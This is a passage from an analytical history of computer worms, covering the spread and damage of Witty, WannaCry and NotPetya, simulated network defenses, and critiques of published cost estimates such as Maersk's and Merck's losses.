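In *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, Shannon and Moore (2004) of CAIDA, an Internet measurement group at the University of California, San Diego, estimate that Witty infected at most 12,000 machines. They tracked the worm with a network telescope at the university that covered about one in every 256 Internet addresses, far more than the Slammer team had covered. The antivirus firm F-Secure thought the estimate too low, because the worm corrupted many machines almost instantly and others were behind firewalls that blocked their scans from reaching the outside Internet. Unlike Slammer's victims, all of Witty's victims had made some effort to secure their machines, since the worm could infect only machines with security software installed.

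Witty, like Slammer, sent packets without waiting for replies. At the height of the outbreak, the average infected machine sent 970 packets a second, and together they sent more than 11 million. With 12,000 targets, a rate of 970 gives K ≈ 0.0027 per second, or about 10 per hour, and a doubling time of a little over four minutes. Slammer's population doubled about thirty times as fast because it had about six times as many targets and each copy scanned several times as fast. Shannon and Moore saw 110 infected machines within the first ten seconds. Starting from 110 machines, the growth equation gives 90 percent infection after 42 minutes, close to the 45 minutes the worm took to reach its peak.

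Researchers disagree about how Witty infected its first 110 machines. Shannon and Moore reasoned that one copy guessing addresses at random could not have infected so many in ten seconds. They concluded that the author had either given the worm a list of vulnerable machines or broken into many of them beforehand. If the author broke into them first, Witty was not strictly a single release. Errata Security (2014) argues that the worm could have started from one machine. The US Defense Department owned about a fifth of all addresses and ran sensors that read traffic sent to whole blocks of them, perhaps half its total. One of the worm's first random packets would have infected a sensor, and the worm would then have spread to others over fast military links. By the time CAIDA saw its first packet, the worm would already have been through several generations. Under either explanation, the head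 start saved the worm about half an hour. Without it, a worm launched from a single machine would still have infected most of the vulnerable population in little more than an hour.

Each copy of Witty sent out 20,000 packets, overwrote a randomly chosen piece of the disk about 65 kilobytes long, and started again, until someone restarted the machine or it crashed. About 60 percent of the infected machines had connections that allowed between 11 and 60 packets a second, so they overwrote part of the disk only once every 6 to 30 minutes. Many of these overwrites would have hit empty space or a file that the machine did not need at that moment, so it kept sending packets. F-Secure observed that on some machines an early overwrite hit something the machine needed.

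Twelve hours after the release, half of the infected machines had gone silent. Shannon and Moore attribute this mainly to the payload crashing them, with help from filtering and cleanup. One can add the loss of machines to the growth equation as a rate d:

da/dt = K·a·(1 − a) − d·a

At the start, when a is close to zero, the worm grows as long as K is larger than d. Losing half the machines in twelve hours corresponds to a d of about 0.06 per hour, while K was about 10. Destruction was therefore more than a hundred times too slow to stop Witty from growing. The payload would have had to disable each machine within about six minutes on average. This calculation treats all machines as equally fast and equally fragile, which they were not, but a better model would hardly close such a large gap.

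Witty's damage could be permanent. Restarting a machine removed Slammer completely, but it could not restore what Witty had overwritten, and Shannon and Moore say that the payload often disabled machines for good. Owners without backups lost whatever documents it had overwritten. Shannon and Moore do not estimate how much data people lost. The total may have been modest, because Witty infected 12,000 machines and probably overwrote only a few places on most of their disks. The same payload on Slammer's 75,000 database servers would have been more serious.

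### How early and how widely to filter

If people are too slow, a network could in principle detect a worm and block it automatically. *Internet Quarantine* uses simulations to estimate how fast such a system would have to react and how much of the Internet would have to take part. The simulated worm is like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and 10 probes a second from each copy. That makes K about 3 per hour, somewhat faster than the real outbreak. A defense counts as completely effective if fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerable machines are infected after 24 hours.

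Chance strongly affects the first minutes of an outbreak, so they ran each case at least 100 times and judged it by the infection level that 95 percent of runs did not exceed. Without any defense, the worm infected 55 percent of its targets after four hours in the average run. In 95 percent of runs, it infected no more than 80 percent.

They compared two defenses, and generously assumed at first that every machine on the Internet takes part and receives each warning at the same moment. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and it worked only if it reacted to each new infection within 20 minutes. That threshold follows from the growth equation. A copy left unblocked for a time R infects about K·R other machines, and the outbreak dies out only if that number is below one, so R must be shorter than 1/K, which is 20 minutes when K is 3 per hour.

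Content filtering blocks packets that match a signature of the worm. A single signature stops every copy, so defenders only have to deploy it before the worm has reached 1 percent of its targets. In the simulation of Code Red, they had two hours to do so.

Faster worms leave less time to respond. At 100 probes a second, holding infections to 10 percent required blacklisting within 3 minutes or content filtering within 18. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within about 2 minutes. By the formula for K, Slammer's 75,000 targets and 4,000 scans a second are equivalent to about 830 probes a second in this simulation, close to the faster case. In the real outbreak, filtering took up to an hour to begin, about 30 times too long. Blacklisting would have had to catch each infected machine in about 12 seconds. Weaver, Staniford and colleagues thought that a defense against Slammer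 would have had between 30 seconds and a minute to act.

The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. Using a map of the 11,582 separately run networks that made up the Internet in July 2001, they simulated content filters either at the edges of customer networks or inside the largest Internet providers. The filters had two hours to react to the simulated Code Red.

| Where the filters are | Share of paths between vulnerable machines that they cover | Machines infected after 24 hours |
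|---|---|---|
| Customers of 75 percent of networks | 75 percent | More than 25 percent |
| The 20 largest providers | 95 percent | Less than half |
| The 40 largest providers | 98 percent | Less than 5 percent |

A few dozen large providers could therefore do more than thousands of smaller networks, because so much traffic passes through them. But when a faster worm sent 100 probes a second in the simulation, filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted.

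Near-complete filtering can still fail against a very fast worm because a small share of paths stays open. Filters at the 100 largest providers covered about 99 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the open 1 percent were spread evenly, the filters would cut K to about a hundredth of its normal value. For Slammer, K would fall from about 300 per hour to about 3, so the worm would spread roughly as fast as the simulated Code Red did with no defense. This calculation is rough because the open paths were not spread evenly.

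Witty would have failed the 1 percent test whatever the reaction time. Shannon and Moore counted 160 infected machines after 30 seconds, and 1 percent of Witty's targets is 120 machines.

The simulations also assumed that a filter can distinguish the worm's traffic from other traffic. Slammer was easy to filter because its packets were all alike and few critical services used the same port. Moore, Paxson and colleagues pointed out that if it had attacked a common service such as the web, blocking its traffic could have done more harm than the worm. Witty's packets were harder to filter because their size varied randomly.

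## WannaCry, 2017: a worldwide outbreak halted by one domain name

On Friday, May 12, 2017, a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files on Windows computers around the world and demanding $300 in Bitcoin to unlock them. It reached many machines, as Slammer had, and damaged data, as Witty had. But it spread much more slowly than either, and after about seven hours a researcher in England stopped most of the damage by registering a domain name.

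### An exploit leaked from the NSA

WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, an exploit the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed for spying. Halstead and Righetti write that the agency kept EternalBlue and related tools for at least five years without disclosing them. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on March 14, 2017. The company nearly always credits whoever reported a flaw, but Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* notes that it credited nobody for this one. The NSA may have warned Microsoft after losing control of the tools. On April 14, an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue and other hacking tools, and WannaCry appeared four weeks later.

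Microsoft criticized the NSA for not reporting the flaw sooner. Three years before the leak, the Obama administration had revised government policy to favor telling vendors about such flaws. Earlier disclosure would have given people years, instead of a month, to install the patch before criminals had the exploit. But Halstead and Righetti point out that spying on terrorists, criminals and rival states can also have social value, so disclosing every flaw would not necessarily make the world better off.

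EternalBlue attacked the part of Windows that shares files between computers. According to Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry*, an attacker could run any code on an unpatched computer by sending it a request in a version of the file-sharing protocol from the early 1990s. The user did not have to open or click on anything. Windows had used newer versions by default since 2006, but Microsoft kept supporting the old one so that older software would still work. Many computers therefore accepted requests in a version that their owners no longer needed.

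### Why so many machines were open to it

The best evidence on the victims comes from England's National Health Service (NHS), which runs its hospitals through organizations called trusts. Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the March patch would have protected them. The UK National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that NHS Digital, the service's IT body, had told trusts to install the patch on March 17 and again on April 28. But the Department of Health had no formal way to check whether they had, and NHS Digital could not force them to install it. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected the computer security of 88 of the 236 trusts, and none had passed.

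Windows XP machines accounted for a minority of the problems that NHS Digital identified, although early discussion often blamed XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing routine patches. In one set of laboratory tests, the worm failed to install itself on XP and sometimes crashed the machine. About 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment still ran XP, including some MRI scanners that only the manufacturer could update.

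Trusts could also have kept the worm out by setting their firewalls to block file-sharing requests from the Internet, whether or not they had patched. Once inside, it could spread automatically through a trust's internal network. Of the 34 trusts it infected, 23 had more staff than the median trust. Some trusts told the auditors that they struggled to combine computer systems after mergers and ended up running many versions of Windows.

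About 400 million computers worldwide ran versions of Windows that WannaCry could attack if they were unpatched. The worm infected roughly 230,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, before it was stopped.

### The unregistered address

Each new copy of WannaCry began by trying to reach a web address, a long string of gibberish ending in ".com", and would shut down if a site there answered. At first nobody had registered the address, so the worm went on to encrypt files and look for more machines.

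Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher then known only as MalwareTech, found the address in a sample of the worm that afternoon. He was supposed to be off work that week (MalwareTech, 2017, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks*). His job was to track botnets, networks of infected machines that take orders from a central server. He assumed the address was meant for such a server and registered it at 15:03 UTC, hoping to find a way to interfere with the worm. The registration cost $10.69, according to a Guardian report quoted by BGR.

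Hutchins told Jack Rhysider, host of the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, in 2025 that he and his colleagues did not realize they had stopped the worm until several hours later, when the news was already on Twitter. The delay may be why the National Audit Office dates the halt to the evening, although the halt came at 15:03 UTC, just after 4 p.m. in Britain. NHS England, which runs the health service, declared a major incident at about the same time but did not decide who would lead the response until 6:45 p.m.

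Hutchins's employer, Kryptos Logic, denied in *WannaCry* (2017) that his discovery was an accident, since registering suspicious addresses was his normal work. Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) adds that many researchers do this, so somebody was bound to register the address. It was luck, though, that registering it halted the outbreak.

WannaCry's slow spread also helped. Halstead and Righetti, citing Chernikova and colleagues (2023), put its doubling time at about 1.2 hours, some 500 times longer than Slammer's. A researcher who found a similar switch in Slammer would have needed to use it within about two minutes. But the 1.2-hour figure cannot describe the whole outbreak. Growing from one machine to 230,000 takes nearly 18 doublings, which would take more than 21 hours at that rate, and WannaCry had only seven hours. Either it spread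 faster at first, or it started on several thousand machines at once.

Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows why it contained the check. The group may have wanted a way to stop the worm, but this was a poor one because anybody who read the code could use it. Kryptos Logic thinks the check was probably a failed attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated system that may answer every web request, even for addresses that don't exist. A worm can therefore be programmed to quit if it gets an answer from a nonsense address. This works reliably only if the worm generates a new address each time. WannaCry always used the same one, so registering it made every connected computer look like a sandbox.

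### What the switch stopped

Once the domain responded, new copies of the worm quit before encrypting anything or spreading. WannaCry kept getting into unpatched machines through EternalBlue, but it did no visible harm there.

Kryptos Logic logged every lookup of the domain. After filtering out irrelevant traffic, it counted roughly 727,000 Internet addresses over about two weeks that probably belonged to victims. Many machines can share one address, and some addresses sent thousands of requests a day. The firm estimated that WannaCry had encrypted files on a few hundred thousand machines before the halt and reached another 2 to 3 million afterward without encrypting their files. Its headline figure of 16 million "averted ransoms" includes repeated infections of the same machines.

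Timing also seems to have affected which hospitals suffered. Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the NHS's North region or its Midlands and East region. NHS England believes the worm reached these trusts earlier in the day, before Hutchins registered the address. At another 21 trusts, machines contacted the address but did not lock anyone out. Some of these trusts had probably caught the worm after the address was registered, though others may have contacted it as part of their own security work.

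### What it did not stop

Files that WannaCry had already encrypted stayed encrypted. A copy checked the address only when it started, so copies already running could keep looking for new machines for up to 24 hours. Each new copy they installed would check the address and stop if it could reach it.

Some machines could not reach the address, perhaps because of a firewall. Kryptos Logic suspected that some network operators had deliberately blocked the address. That would have been a reasonable response to most malicious software, but here it disabled the protection. Halstead and Righetti conclude that encryption continued after the halt, at a much slower rate.

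The protection also depended on keeping a website running. Attackers repeatedly flooded the site with traffic, some of it from Mirai, a botnet that had helped knock major websites offline the year before. Kryptos Logic kept the site online with help from companies including Cloudflare and Amazon. If it had gone down during the first two days, new copies of the worm would have started encrypting files again.

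Other people soon released altered versions. On May 15, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported one that looked up a different address. The firm registered that address too and saw about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original program. It found that such versions hardly spread, because researchers registered the new addresses quickly and many organizations had already taken precautions. A version without a kill switch appeared a few days later.

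WannaCry persisted for years. In 2018 it forced the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to suspend production. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, written for the security firm Sophos, reports that it was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak. *Ransomware*, a review of such attacks on Windows networks, reports that over a million machines on the public Internet still had the old file-sharing protocol enabled in May 2019. Some of them would have been safe, because a patched machine could still use the protocol.

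### The effect on England's hospitals

WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. It infected 34 of them and locked staff out of their devices. Only a few of the other 46 had any infected machines. But many of the 46 shut down email and other systems as a precaution, because they had not received central advice early enough. Some also lost access to records they shared with infected trusts. As in 1988, turning off email made it harder to coordinate the response. Staff wrote notes on paper and exchanged information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

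The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices and 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS's total. Five trusts had to send some emergency patients elsewhere, and two were still doing so the following Tuesday. The attack began on a Friday, which spared most family doctors' practices because they tend to close at weekends.

NHS England counted 6,912 canceled appointments but did not collect figures for repeat appointments. It used the usual ratio of repeat to first appointments to estimate a total of about 19,500. The National Audit Office could not say how many patients had gone to other emergency departments, because nobody had kept count.

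*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used routine hospital records to compare the week of the attack with the rest of April to June 2017, and infected trusts with uninfected ones. Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients a day and saw 6 percent fewer people in their emergency departments. They canceled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. Across all trusts, however, activity was close to normal, which suggests that other hospitals took in many of the patients who needed urgent care. Cancellations are also common in any week, and the NHS had recorded about 164,000 in the week before the attack.

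### Deaths

No NHS organization reported harm to a patient. Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, either across all trusts or between infected trusts and the rest. They call mortality a crude measure of harm, and their count left out deaths on hospital wards. Hospitals canceled urgent appointments for at least 139 people with suspected cancer, and any harm from those delays would have appeared much later.

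The comparison could also have missed a small rise in deaths. The confidence interval runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day, or roughly 20 fewer to 20 more over a week across all the infected trusts with emergency departments. A large number of immediate deaths is therefore unlikely.

### Costs to the health service

Ghafur and colleagues valued the treatment that infected hospitals did not provide at £5.9 million, with a confidence interval of £3.6 million to £8.2 million. The Department of Health estimated a cost of about £92 million, made up of £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for extra IT support during the attack and about £73 million for restoring systems and data afterward.

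The estimates differ mostly because they cover different things. The lower figure leaves out family doctors and all repair work, so it is too low as a total. One large London trust, Barts Health, put its own losses at £4.8 million, including the cost of outside experts. But the department's figure for lost output assumes that the attack disrupted 1 percent of NHS services, whereas Ghafur and colleagues measured what hospitals actually did. The recovery bill is the largest part of the higher estimate and the hardest to check, because most infected trusts could not say what the attack cost them.

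### Estimates of the worldwide damage

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they made two of their own. For an upper limit, they assumed that each infection cost as much as one by NotPetya, a more destructive worm released the following month. At about $17,000 per machine, 230,000 infections would have cost about $4 billion. They expect the true figure to be lower because WannaCry encrypted mainly data files, which specialists could sometimes recover, while NotPetya made whole disks unusable.

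Their second estimate starts from the £5.9 million in losses that Ghafur and colleagues found. They scaled it up from hospitals to the whole NHS and then to the world, and arrived at about $1 billion. They have little confidence in this figure because each step depends on subjective assumptions. Other ways of scaling the same losses produce very different totals.

| Method | Worldwide damage |
|---|---|
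| Hospital losses, scaled to the NHS and then the world | About $1 billion |
| NotPetya's cost per machine, times 230,000 | About $4 billion |
| Hospital losses as a share of the NHS budget, applied to the world economy | $4.4 billion |
| The Department of Health's estimate, scaled in the same way | $68 billion |

The figures in the last two rows are calculated as if WannaCry hurt the whole world economy as badly as it hurt the NHS. That is very unlikely, because the NHS was one of the worst-hit organizations. Halstead and Righetti mention these figures only in a note, and their own estimate is $1 billion to $4 billion.

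Other published estimates put the damage at $4 billion or $8 billion. Both figures come from Cyence, a cyber-insurance firm, but Halstead and Righetti could find neither the original source nor any calculation behind them. The $4 billion figure matches their upper limit but can't confirm it, because it's unclear how the figure was calculated.

The number of infections is uncertain too. Kryptos Logic's log could not record machines that the worm had encrypted before the halt, unless they restarted and looked up the address again. Kryptos Logic presumed that the widely reported total of 200,000 came from its own log. If so, many of the machines in that total may never have had their files encrypted. But the firm separately estimated that a few hundred thousand machines were encrypted, which is of the same order, so an error in the count would probably change the cost estimate less than the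 choice of method does.

### What the ransom earned

WannaCry made little money. By the Thursday after the attack, victims had paid just under $86,000, according to figures from the Bitcoin-tracking firm Elliptic in PYMNTS's *Hacker Tracker*. If every victim had paid, the total would have been at least $60 million. By mid-June, victims had made 327 payments worth about $130,000. Even on the lowest estimate of the damage, the worm cost its victims more than $7,000 for every dollar it earned. CryptoWall, an earlier ransomware program, made $325 million from about 406,000 attempted infections, according to The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic*.

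Large organizations often had backups or kept their data on central servers, so many had no need to pay. Paying was also unlikely to work. Most ransomware creates a separate Bitcoin address for each victim, which lets the attackers see who has paid. Because of a bug, WannaCry used the same three addresses for everybody, so the attackers could not match a payment to a machine. Hutchins recalled that analysts spotted the problem almost at once and told the press that victims should not pay. No NHS organization paid the ransom.

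### Was the release an accident?

Hutchins told Rhysider that the code showed many signs of being unfinished, and that WannaCry might have escaped before its developers meant to release it. The payment bug fits that explanation, since it defeated the worm's apparent purpose. Halstead and Righetti suggest that an early escape might also explain the kill switch, which the developers could have planned to remove.

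But people also release faulty worms on purpose. Morris released his deliberately, though it had an error that overloaded the machines it infected, and the first version of Code Red barely spread because of a bug. WannaCry's creators also had a reason to hurry, because more people were installing the patch every week. A rushed release would have left much the same flaws in the code as an accidental one. WannaCry already had working encryption and ransom notes in many languages, which seems like a lot of preparation for a test version.

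The authors' behavior during the outbreak is weak evidence against an accident. Morris tried to stop his worm but had no way to do it. WannaCry's authors, whom the US and British governments later linked to North Korea, could have stopped theirs by registering the address, but left it unregistered for seven hours. They may not have noticed the outbreak in time, or may have feared that registering it would identify them. An accident remains possible, but a deliberate release of unfinished code explains the evidence at least as well.

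## NotPetya, 2017: a weapon aimed at Ukraine that hit firms worldwide

NotPetya appeared on June 27, 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, and used the same leaked exploit, EternalBlue. It encrypted Windows computers and demanded Bitcoin, but its creators wanted to damage Ukraine, not collect ransom. Western governments later identified them as Russian military intelligence. Unlike WannaCry, the worm spread inside organizations' own networks and did not search the open Internet for victims. It still reached at least 65 countries, because many foreign firms had offices in Ukraine, and it infected companies in Russia too.

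### A release through a tax program

The worm got into Ukrainian businesses through M.E.Doc, a program for filing tax returns. *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study by Steinberg, Stepan and Neary (2021), reports that about a million businesses used the program, or 80 percent of those in Ukraine. The attackers reportedly stole a password from an employee of Intellect Service, the firm that made M.E.Doc, and exploited a server that nobody had updated in four years. They then hid backdoors in the program's updates, which customers installed like any others.

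Accounts of the timing differ. The summary of Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) says the worm arrived with an update on June 22 and lay dormant for five days. But the laboratory's more detailed analysis suggests that the June 22 update contained only a backdoor, and that the attackers delivered the worm on June 27. Data that Microsoft collected from customers' computers that morning showed M.E.Doc loading the malicious file. If the detailed analysis is right, the attackers could still have called off the attack on June 26.

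The attackers had to direct the break-in at Intellect Service, but the worm spread without their direction. NotPetya also had an advantage over the Morris worm because it started inside many organizations at once, through a program they trusted.

### Why patched machines were not safe

A large company usually connects its offices in different countries through a private network. The security firm Palo Alto Networks (2017) observed that most of the affected organizations were in Ukraine, but that the worm had also crossed national borders inside the networks of global organizations with Ukrainian offices. The worm could use EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines, and it had a second way of spreading that Microsoft's patch for EternalBlue did not stop.

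Windows kept logged-in users' passwords in the computer's memory, where a tool called Mimikatz could find them. Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, wrote Mimikatz in 2011 to demonstrate the weakness, which Microsoft at first dismissed. According to Steinberg and colleagues, Russian agents forced Delpy to hand over the code, and he then published it so that defenders could prepare. Criminals also adopted it.

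NotPetya used Mimikatz to collect passwords from each infected machine, then used them to log in to others. This worked even on patched machines because the passwords were correct. One unpatched machine could endanger a whole network of patched ones, especially if an administrator had logged in to it. That apparently happened at the Danish shipping company Maersk. Idaho National Laboratory reports that an administrator used the infected M.E.Doc server in Maersk's Ukrainian office on June 26, the day before the attack, and that the worm picked up the password there.

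The worm could infect a company whose machines were all patched, because it could enter through M.E.Doc's own updates. In its *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017), Maersk told shareholders that updates to Windows and to antivirus software "were not an effective protection in this case." That fairly describes the password problem, but it omits some of the company's own weaknesses. Some of its servers had been running Windows 2000, which Microsoft no longer supported. Steinberg and colleagues, drawing on Andy Greenberg's reporting for *Wired*, write that IT executives had also warned that the network had too few internal barriers. Staff planned and budgeted a redesign, but it never went ahead because it was not among the goals that determined IT executives' pay.

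Barriers between networks protected some companies. The worm crippled TNT Express, a European delivery firm that FedEx had bought in May 2016, but did not affect the other FedEx companies. The advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, partly because its systems were not fully integrated. Microsoft created a barrier during the attack by disconnecting all of Ukraine from its network, although it was about to close its accounts for the year. Its security chief, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*, learned at 4:13 a.m. that the worm had infected a vendor's device in Ukraine, and said the company had "seconds to make the decision."

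### How many machines

Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) reports that more than 12,500 machines in Ukraine encountered the worm, and that the company then found infections in another 64 countries, for a total of 65. Microsoft later put the total at fewer than 20,000 machines, over 70 percent of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*.

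That total must be much too low, because Maersk alone had to replace at least 45,000 computers. Microsoft could count only the machines that reported to it, and a company whose network is down sends few reports. The Ukrainian share is uncertain for the same reason. If Microsoft missed most of the machines at large foreign firms, fewer than 70 percent of the infections were in Ukraine.

### A wiper disguised as ransomware

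NotPetya was so named to distinguish it from Petya, a ransomware program of 2016. Petya encrypted the index that records where each file is on a computer's disk, and the attackers offered to reverse the damage for a payment. Ransomware can work as a business only if the attackers can recover each victim's key. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, notes that NotPetya was not even designed to keep track of the decryption codes. Nobody, including the people who released the worm, could decrypt the data.

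NotPetya was a wiper, a program that destroys data, and the ransom note was a disguise. The worm also restarted each machine and showed a false message saying that Windows was repairing the disk. Idaho National Laboratory thinks this was meant to give the worm time to finish before anyone responded.

Unlike some of WannaCry's victims, a company hit by NotPetya could get its data back only if another copy had survived somewhere else.

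### Maersk: seven minutes

Maersk is the best-documented victim. The company reported to its shareholders, its executives spoke at conferences, and Greenberg's reporting described the recovery from the inside. These accounts agree on the main events but not on all the details.

In 2017 Maersk ran 76 ports and about 800 ships, with nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity. The worm got in through a computer in Odessa that had M.E.Doc installed. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* reports that Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, said in 2019 that the worm did most of its damage within seven minutes. Idaho National Laboratory also says it spread in seven minutes, and that the encryption took about an hour.

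If the worm started on one server and doubled steadily, it would have had to double about every 27 seconds to reach 45,000 machines in seven minutes. That is roughly three times Slammer's doubling time and about 1/160 of WannaCry's. The real growth was probably less regular, because one administrator's password could give the worm access to many machines at once. Staff needed about two hours to disconnect the global network, and by then they could save very little.

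Seventeen of Maersk's 76 ports could not operate normally. Crane operators could not load or unload ships, trucks queued at the gates, and refrigerated containers needed temporary power to keep their contents from spoiling. The booking system was also down. Staff at affected ports eventually went back to paper and took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts.

Maersk told shareholders that it kept full control of its ships and that six of its nine businesses, including towage and tankers, operated normally. Idaho National Laboratory, working from public sources, says that tugboat and oil tanker operations also had trouble. Maersk was in a better position to know, but it also had a reason to reassure investors.

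### The copy in Ghana

Maersk hired the consulting firm Deloitte to run the recovery from an emergency center in Britain, where up to 600 people worked at a time. They found backups for most individual servers but could not find a copy of the directory that listed the company's users and machines and determined which users could access which systems. Without it, they had no easy way to restore the logistics data.

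About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each held a copy of the directory and kept it in sync with the others. If a few servers failed, the rest could restore them, but the worm wiped the controllers at the same time. Powell said that NotPetya was designed to destroy online backups. It may not have needed a special design to do that, since every copy was on the same network.

One copy of the data survived because a power cut had taken a controller in Ghana offline before the worm struck. Steinberg and colleagues, citing Greenberg's reporting, write that staff in Britain called hundreds of colleagues around the world before they learned of the intact controller. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to Britain.

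Powell instead placed the power cut in Lagos and said the disk went to Copenhagen. He had not yet joined the company in 2017, and the handover in Nigeria may explain the confusion. In both accounts, Maersk's only copy of the directory survived by accident. Even with that copy, restoring the directory took nine days, and Powell thought a company should aim to do it in one day.

Accounts of the rebuilding vary more. ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack* quotes the best-known one, which Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave at Davos in January 2018. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* describes a larger and slower job.

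| Account | Scale | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Snabe, Maersk's chairman | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications reinstalled | 10 days |
| Idaho National Laboratory | 3,500 of 6,200 servers and 49,000 computers replaced | 13 days for global applications, several weeks for everything |
| Deloitte | More than 60,000 PCs infected | 5 weeks |
| Steinberg and colleagues | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs rebuilt | 10 days for the network, nearly 2 months for full recovery |

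The recovery times mostly measure different things. Ten days probably describes the main reinstallation, and repairs continued for months afterward. Customers noticed improvements sooner. According to the interim report, Maersk's shipping line could take bookings from existing customers two days after the attack, and the affected businesses gradually returned to more normal operation in the week of July 3.

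### What it cost Maersk

In August 2017 Maersk expected to lose $200 million to $300 million from NotPetya, mostly in lost July revenue. It reported a loss of $250 million to $300 million in its annual report, according to FreshPlaza's *Maersk experiences increasing turnover on growing container market*. In 2019 its former technology chief put the loss at $350 million, of which $30 million was for recovery. Some employees reportedly suspected that the official figure was too low.

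Even $350 million was only about 1 percent of Maersk's 2016 revenue. Snabe said shipping volume fell by just 20 percent during the outage because staff did the rest of the work by hand. Maersk left its profit forecast for the year unchanged.

These figures leave out losses at other companies. The head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers alone had tens of millions of dollars in unreimbursed costs. Powell described a European clothing retailer that relied on Maersk for nearly all its shipments and risked running out of clothes to sell.

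### TNT and Merck

TNT took longer to recover. Three weeks after the attack, FedEx (2017) announced that all of TNT's depots were working, but customers still faced widespread delays and staff were doing much of the work by hand. FedEx had no insurance covering the attack. It also warned that TNT might never recover all of the critical business data the worm had encrypted.

That warning proved too pessimistic. In its next annual report, FedEx (2018) said that TNT had recovered its critical business data and fully restored its critical systems by the quarter that ended in November 2017. The report does not explain how TNT recovered the data, or whether it lost less important data. FedEx estimated the cost at $400 million, mainly from lost shipments, or about 0.6 percent of the whole group's revenue for the year. Maersk lost a somewhat larger share.

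The American drug company Merck lost more than either. Crosignani and colleagues, who compiled losses from company filings and press reports, put Merck's costs for 2017 at about $670 million. The worm interrupted research, manufacturing and sales, and left the company unable to supply some vaccines to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Steinberg and colleagues give $870 million, a figure from an insurance trade group.

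### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

The usual estimate of NotPetya's total damage is $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment, and later accounts repeat it without showing the calculation. The number of infected machines can't be used to check it. Divided among the 20,000 infected machines in Microsoft's count, $10 billion would be $500,000 each. At $17,000 per machine, the figure Halstead and Righetti used in their upper estimate for WannaCry, it would imply nearly 600,000 infected machines.

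Johansmeyer, in *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*, disputes the common claim that NotPetya was the costliest cyberattack in history. He collected published estimates for 21 attacks since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million and affected many companies. Adjusted for inflation, the estimate for NotPetya is $11.9 billion, below the average of $14.8 billion. The estimates for SoBig and MyDoom, two worms of 2003 and 2004, are more than $65 billion each.

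Johansmeyer himself says, though, that many of the estimates come from popular websites and company blogs, and that almost none has a published method. His list is a good reason to doubt that NotPetya holds the record for damage, but it can't establish that SoBig did more than five times as much damage as NotPetya.

### Measuring the losses of customers

Crosignani and colleagues took a more careful approach, identifying eight listed companies that the worm had hit directly. Those companies reported costs totaling $1.8 billion, most of it at Merck, FedEx, Maersk and the food company Mondelez. The researchers then used a database of business relationships to find 233 customers of the eight companies.

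To estimate what the customers lost, they compared them with similar firms in the same country, industry and size group that did not buy from any of the eight. Suppose two American manufacturers of medical equipment are about the same size, and one ships with Maersk while the other uses a line that escaped the worm. If their profits had followed similar paths before June 2017 and then diverged, the disruption at Maersk is a likely reason. In symbols, where P is annual operating profit divided by assets,

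effect = (change in P for customers) − (change in P for similar firms)

The attack lowered customers' P by 1.3 percentage points, about a quarter of the typical firm's P. P fell by 2.9 points among customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry, while those with five or more showed no loss. The customers drew on their cash and bank credit, and did not noticeably cut jobs or investment. In 2018 they were more likely to have stopped buying from the affected supplier.

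The effect is harder to convert into dollars. Crosignani and colleagues say they arrived at $7.3 billion by combining the 1.3 points with the number of firms, their assets and their profitability in each size group. Readers can use the paper's summary statistics to reconstruct the calculation.

| Size group | Customers (approx.) | Average assets | Profit as a share of assets | Total annual profit (approx.) |
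|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 53 | $0.6 billion | 0 percent | $0 |
| Second | 54 | $5.5 billion | 6 percent | $18 billion |
| Third | 53 | $26 billion | 7 percent | $99 billion |
| Largest | 54 | $136 billion | 6 percent | $442 billion |

The published figure of $7.3 billion is 1.3 percent of the customers' total profits of about $558 billion. But the study found that the ratio of profits to assets fell by 1.3 percentage points, not that profits fell by 1.3 percent. The customers' assets total about $9.1 trillion, so a fall of that size would be $118 billion a year. The published figure appears to rest on a mistake, or on a very cautious shortcut, since the paper calls it conservative.

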